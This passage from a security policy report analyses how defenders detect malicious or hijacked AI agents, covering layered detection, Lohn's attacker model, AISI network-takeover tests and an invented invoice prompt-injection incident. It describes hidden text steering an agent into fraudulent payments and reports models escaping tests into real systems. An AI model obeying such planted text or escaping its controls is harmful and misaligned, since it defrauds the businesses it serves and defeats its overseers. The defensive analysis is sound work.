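*False reports* do more damage when many organisations act on them automatically. If one false alert leads 1,000 companies to pause an agent at a cost of $200 each, the total cost is $200,000. Attackers can also plant false signals, as some have done with honeypots. An exchange can limit the damage by recording where each signal came from, asking for a second source before recommending a block, and giving every block an expiry date. It could send urgent warnings earlier if it asks companies only to search their logs,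 which is much less disruptive when the warning is wrong.

*Small organisations* may get an accurate warning and be unable to use it. Many local governments have fewer than five security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), and changes in federal support for the Multi-State ISAC have left them with more of the work. The Center's pilot with OpenAI, announced in September, will test whether OpenAI's technology can help them find weaknesses and decide what to fix first. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens said the government should give such teams detection rules for the tools they already have. Without such help, a warning may even be unwelcome because, as John Strand noted, organisations may have to answer for what they did after receiving it.

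Attackers can read public alerts as easily as defenders can. Security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol to limit who sees sensitive information. Its labels run from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is labelled "clear". For an agent attack, a provider could first send the server addresses and account details to the victims and to companies that can shut the attacker out. It could then publish the behaviour to watch for, which is harder for the attacker to change.

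A provider that warns some organisations first may never warn the rest. Mittelsteadt and colleagues complain that providers have shared reports early with unnamed "partners" and left everyone else waiting. A provider could avoid this by publishing its rules for who gets early notice and, when it sends a private alert, setting a date for the public one.

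## What does combining layers achieve, and when do they fail together?

Defenders can notice an agent through activity monitoring, identity checks, decoys, triage or a warning from another organisation. Combining these layers helps most when each catches agents that the others miss, and much less when one kind of attack or one broken part can defeat them all.

### What can each layer catch?

In the table below, "yes" means a layer can catch most incidents of that kind if it works well, and "in part" means it will miss many even then. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

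| Layer | Attacker-run agent | Hijacked agent | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity monitoring | In part: the victim sees the agent's effects but not its instructions, and an agent with a valid password may look ordinary | Yes, if the owner records what the agent read and checks whole sequences of actions | Yes, for the operator, who can compare actions with the task's limits; outsiders see only an intruder |
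| Identity checks | No: attackers rarely register their agents, and many harmless agents have no ID either | In part: the ID stays valid, so only actions outside the agent's scope or usual pattern stand out | In part: the same checks work unless the agent logs in with a password it has found |
| Decoys | In part: the agent has to touch one | In part: an agent that misuses only its everyday tools never meets one | In part: the agent has to stray from its task or use a key nobody gave it |
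| AI triage | In part: it can pick out a real alert but can't find an attack that raised none | In part: the attacker's text may mislead the triage model too | In part: the alert may look like a noisy test |
| Information sharing | In part: later victims benefit, but the first gets no warning | In part: it helps when the same malicious text or tool reaches several companies | No, while it is happening, though a report can lead other operators to search old records |

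No layer gets a "yes" in every column, which supports the claim that no single mechanism is enough. Activity monitoring comes closest, but mainly for the agent's owners. For a control incident, almost everything depends on the operator's logs, so a developer that doesn't read them has little else to rely on.

Triage and information sharing also differ from the other layers because they need a signal from another source. A company with all five layers has only three ways of its own to detect an agent. If all three miss it, a better triage system won't help.

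### How much do three detectors catch together?

Suppose a company's activity monitoring catches 60% of attacks, its identity checks 50% and its decoys 40%. If the three miss attacks independently, all of them miss 12% of attacks (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6), and at least one catches the other 88%.

Now suppose that all three detectors miss the same fifth of attacks, perhaps because those agents do their damage with permitted actions and never explore. If their overall rates are unchanged, they must catch 75%, 62.5% and 50% of the other four fifths. All three miss 0.25 × 0.375 × 0.5 = 4.7% of that group, so together they catch 95.3% of 80%, or about 76% of all attacks. The company misses about twice as many attacks as before, although each detector scores the same when tested alone.

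A fourth detector that catches half of all attacks would raise the total to 94% if it were independent of the rest. If it had the same blind spot as the others, the total would rise only from 76% to 79%, and adding more such detectors could never raise it above 80%. A specialised detector that caught half of the attacks in the blind spot and nothing else would raise the total to 86%, even though it would catch only 10% of all attacks and so look like the worst of the four when tested alone.

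A company can check whether its detectors fail together by running 100 simulated attacks and recording which detectors notice each one. If the detectors' individual miss rates imply that 12 attacks would get past all of them if they failed independently, but 24 do, the detectors probably share a blind spot. The results will look better than they should if the people who wrote the simulated attacks have the same blind spot.

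Defenders also get more than one chance to detect an intruder, because it usually needs many steps to reach its goal. If an intruder needs 20 steps and a detector catches each with 5% probability, the intruder goes undetected 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. At 10% per step, this falls to 12%. A weak detector can therefore be quite useful against a long intrusion, provided its misses are independent. If instead it misses every step in a fifth of intrusions and catches 12.5% of steps in the rest, the average is still 10% per step, but the intruder goes undetected 26% of the time.

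### Lohn's model of attackers that retry and learn

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) calculates how many defences would hold against a very large number of AI attackers. Worms and botnets already attack on a large scale. Their copies all try the same thing, so a defence that stops one usually stops the rest, but agents could make each attempt different.

Lohn first treats defences as simple barriers. Each of *n* defences fails against a given attempt with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the attempt succeeds only if they all fail. With *N* attempts, the chance of at least one breach is

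*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

If *N* attackers each face *n* defences that each fail with probability *p*, the chance that at least one attacker gets through is roughly *N* times *p*ⁿ when that chance is small. Each extra defence multiplies the risk by *p*, so adding defences can offset a much larger increase in attackers. In Lohn's example, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk from five attackers at 0.1%. By the same formula, about 27 such defences would keep the risk from five million attackers at or below that level.

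In Lohn's second version, the barriers only delay attackers. An attacker takes time *τ* to get through each one, and defenders discover the attacker at a rate *λ*, so the chance of getting through all *n* undiscovered is e^(−*λτn*). If both sides speed up equally, this chance stays the same, although attackers can attempt more attacks each year. A change in relative speed matters more. With ten defences and *λτ* equal to 1, an attack succeeds about once in 22,000 tries. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders don't, it succeeds about once in 150. Lohn notes that defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by limiting file transfers or requiring a person's approval for risky actions.

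The third version covers attackers that learn. Once an attacker has broken a barrier, it stays broken for all later attempts. On average, the attacker fails *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* times before getting through all the barriers. For 15 barriers that each fail 5% of the time, that is 285 failed attempts. The same 15 barriers would be practically unbeatable in the first version of the model, where all of them have to fail at once, but they only delay an attacker that learns.

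Detection restores much of the barriers' value, because every failed attempt may expose the attacker. Lohn assumes that defenders notice each attempt with probability *d*, and that when they do, they remove the attacker and repair every broken barrier, so the attacker has to start again. Lohn calculates the chance of getting through unnoticed as (1 − *d*) raised to the power *n*(1 − *p*)/*p*. With 15 barriers, *p* and *d* both at 5%, and 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is about 4%. Doubling the detection rate cuts this to about one in 100 million.

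These figures are too optimistic, because the formula gives every attacker the average number of failed attempts. In reality the number would vary, and an attacker that happened to break each barrier quickly would give defenders few chances to notice it. Among 100,000 attackers, some will be very lucky. Averaging over luck, the chance of passing one barrier unnoticed is *p*/(*p* + *d* − *pd*), which comes to 51% in this example, while Lohn's formula gives 38%. Over 15 barriers, the difference makes each attacker about 100 times as likely to succeed:

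| Defences against 100,000 attackers | Chance of a breach, Lohn's formula | Chance of a breach, allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|
| 15 barriers, 5% failure, 5% detection | 4% | 99% |
| Detection doubled to 10% | 1 in 100 million | 1.2% |
| Failure halved to 2.5% | 1 in 100 million | 0.9% |
| Barriers doubled to 30 | 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |

Lohn's main conclusion still holds after this correction. Using 22 barriers instead of 15 would bring the risk back to about 4%, and doubling the detection rate still turns a near-certain breach into an unlikely one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues use the model to argue that modest improvements in detection can sharply reduce attackers' success, and the corrected figures support that claim. But the "one in 100 million" figure is not an estimate of a real company's risk.

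#### How realistic are the assumptions?

The model treats detection and removal as one event. At Hugging Face, early alerts didn't lead to removal, and OpenAI's first repair didn't keep its agents contained. *d* should therefore be the chance that somebody notices an attempt, acts on it and closes the right security holes, which may be much lower than the chance of an alert.

Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. This is plausible for rival criminals but not for 1,000 copies of an agent run by one group. The copies could share notes, as OpenAI's agents did. If one copy tells the rest how it broke a barrier, they can still use that method after defenders remove the first copy.

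Many attacks face far fewer than 15 barriers. Lohn acknowledges that a service exposed to the internet may have only a couple of defences, and a hijacked agent starts inside most of them. With three barriers left and the same 5% rates, one attacker would get through unnoticed about 13% of the time.

Some of the model's assumptions are unfavourable to defenders. In the model, repairing a barrier after one attack does not stop other attackers, whereas in reality a new password or security update keeps all of them out. This difference could matter a lot if many agents look for the same flaws.

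Independence is probably the weakest assumption. If a fault in a shared log system makes one campaign in 1,000 invisible, about 100 of the 100,000 attackers can keep trying indefinitely, and extra barriers will only delay them. Lohn has written more pessimistically since the paper. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an op-ed in which Lohn said defence in depth breaks down against adaptive attackers working at scale.

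### What can agents break through today?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has recently measured how well agents get through barriers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and stronger security controls than an earlier test network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

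| OpenAI model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its test networks before. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. No security team was watching, either.

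The lack of active defenders matters most here because the tests measured the barriers and not the chance of detection. When Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on an easier network in April, AISI noted that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. If defenders had had a 5% chance of noticing each of that attack's 32 steps, an agent would have finished unseen about 19% of the time. With a 10% chance per step, it would have done so about 3% of the time. Defenders would also have had time to respond on Zero Energy if an alert came early. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, long enough for several 45-minute investigations.

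Lohn's 100,000 attackers do not seem far-fetched, since 100,000 campaigns at $168 each would cost about $17 million. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the protection that companies get from the shortage of skilled intruders. A 50-person software company rarely faces an expert attack, even if its defences are poor, because the experts have more valuable targets. Cheap agents would remove much of that protection.

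For now, attackers can't buy GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, so they may have to use weaker open models. In 2025, open models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal cyber tests. AISI later found a smaller gap, but cautioned that open models might not match the more recent jumps in ability. Even the best models still fail against many real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

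### An invented incident, minute by minute

A building firm uses an agent that reads its invoice inbox, updates suppliers' details, and can pay up to $20,000 at a time. A fake invoice arrives with instructions in hidden text for the agent to change a regular supplier's bank details, pay everything the firm owes that supplier, and look for other accounts it could use.

| Time | What happens | What the layers pick up |
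|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads the fake invoice | The log marks the text as coming from outside, without an alert |
| 10:01 | The agent changes the supplier's bank details | Identity checks find nothing wrong, because the ID is valid and the change is within the agent's permissions |
| 10:02 | The agent looks up what the firm owes | Activity monitoring links the outside text to the new bank details and raises a medium-severity alert |
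| 10:03 | The agent prepares payments | The triage model reads on the invoice that the supplier has changed banks, and closes the alert |
| 10:04 | The agent sends $9,000 at once and queues another $110,000 for 10:15 | The bank accepts the agent's ID, and each payment is below the limit |
| 10:06 | The agent finds a password in a shared folder and tries it | The password is a honeytoken and raises a high-severity alert |
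| 10:07 | The agent keeps searching | The triage system connects the two alerts |
| 10:08 | An automatic rule revokes the agent's credentials and freezes its queued payments | Containment is complete |
| 10:50 | An analyst confirms the hijacking and calls the bank | The bank passes the thief's account number to other banks |
| 14:00 | The firm's industry group warns its members | One member paid a similar invoice at 11:30; another finds the invoice before its agent does |

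Containment saved $110,000 but came too late to stop the loss of $9,000. The margin was only seven minutes, so the firm would have lost the full $119,000 if the rule had waited for the analyst. The firm was also lucky that the attacker wanted more than the payments and instructed the agent to look for other accounts. Otherwise the agent would never have tried the honeytoken, and the next sign of trouble might have been the real supplier asking for its money a month later.

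The first signal arrived at 10:02, before any money had left. If wrongly pausing the agent costs $200, pausing it to prevent a $119,000 loss is worthwhile when more than about one in 600 such alerts is real. The firm would have done better to hold payments automatically after any alert of this kind than to let the triage model close the alert. Better still, it could require an employee to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before the first payment to a new account. That call would have stopped the theft even if no alert had been raised.

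### Shared causes of failure

In this example, one false explanation misled both the invoice agent and the model that checked its alerts. This is more likely when a company uses the same model for both, since text that misleads one copy may well mislead another. A model can also repeat a mistake across every alert from one attack, as Gemini 4 did in Canale's tests. Using a different model to check alerts may help, and the company can test this by giving that model the text that misled the first.

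A failure of the *central log store* could do more damage. Suppose the building firm's store had stopped accepting records at 09:55. Activity monitoring would have had no data, the honeytoken's alert might never have arrived, and the triage model would have had nothing to sort, so the analysts would have seen nothing unusual. An intruder with administrator access could cause the same failure deliberately. The firm can send alerts from decoys by a second route, such as directly to a phone. It can also generate a harmless test event every few minutes and raise an alarm whenever one fails to arrive.

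*Shared credentials* are dangerous because one administrator account may control the EDR software, the logs and the identity system. Whoever steals it can disable all three. Responders may also need that account to revoke the intruder's access, in which case the intruder can lock them out. A separate emergency account, kept offline and tested regularly, would let them back in.

Companies that use the same supplier may also share its mistakes, as the break-ins during Irregular's tests for several AI developers suggest. But products from different suppliers may not exchange data easily, which makes it harder to correlate signals the way Hugging Face did.

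Finally, every alert may end up with the same person. A company with five excellent detectors but nobody on duty at the weekend may have no working response until Monday. Before buying another detector, a company should list what each layer needs to raise an alarm and get a response, including staff. It can then make one of these unavailable during an exercise, repeat a simulated attack and see which alarms still reach someone.

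### Would the money be better spent on prevention?

Many security officials think organisations should first do more to keep agents out, by installing updates, limiting permissions and protecting passwords. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Its chief executive, Richard Horne, likewise blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for far too long (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and install updates within hours, according to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026).

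The control incidents of 2026 also support this view. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of the models that escaped from tests that summer got into real systems by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Deleting an exposed key stops an attacker's agent, a hijacked agent or one that has strayed from its task, without anyone working out which it is. It also causes no false alarms and works when nobody is on duty. A small water utility can close an unnecessary remote login once, but it has to pay for monitoring every month and keep somebody ready to respond.

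Automation may not reduce that burden quickly. Martin also reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that automated defences will struggle to keep up.

Supporters of detection reply that prevention will sometimes fail. The cyber agency NCSC New Zealand points out that AI shortens the time between when a flaw is discovered and when attackers use it, which leaves less time to install an update. Attackers may also use flaws for which no update exists. The agency therefore tells organisations to assume that somebody will get in, and to monitor their networks as well as meet minimum standards. Zero Energy is good evidence for this advice because it followed many recommended practices, and two models still found ways in that its builders had not planned.

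Least privilege also offers limited protection when the owner's own agent causes the harm. The invoice agent needed permission to pay suppliers, and the attacker misused that permission. The NCSC's advice on deploying agents combines the two approaches. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC recommends giving an agent the least access for the shortest time, and not deploying one whose actions the owner can't monitor or contain.

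Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and companies to prioritize detection because other work depends on it. Nobody can shut down an attacker's servers without first finding them, and governments can't judge how much to spend on a threat they can't measure. This is a good argument for public money, since one company's detections can protect many others. It is a weaker argument for a company that is a year behind on software updates, because installing them doesn't require knowing who is attacking.

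The theoretical paper *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) helps explain how the two kinds of spending fit together. It models a system as a set of routes, where money spent defending a route makes it more expensive to attack. In its example of a data centre with a public front end and a database behind it, the best plan spends half the budget on each. Spending everything on the database would be disastrous, because an attacker could take the front end at no cost. The paper also finds that a defender who learns from past attacks can arrive at the best plan without working it out in advance. A defender can only learn from attacks it has noticed, so detection also helps show where prevention is needed.

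Lohn's model supports this. In the corrected version, the chance of passing a barrier unnoticed depends mainly on the ratio of the barrier's failure rate, *p*, to the detection rate, *d*, so halving *p* helps about as much as doubling *d*. The better choice is whichever costs less, which will usually be prevention for an organisation with exposed logins, shared keys and old software. Once those are fixed, further hardening costs more, and a few honeytokens or a monitored log may reduce the risk more cheaply. However, if *d* is zero, an attacker that can keep trying will eventually get through any barrier that sometimes fails, so even a small organisation needs some way of noticing an intruder and somebody to call.
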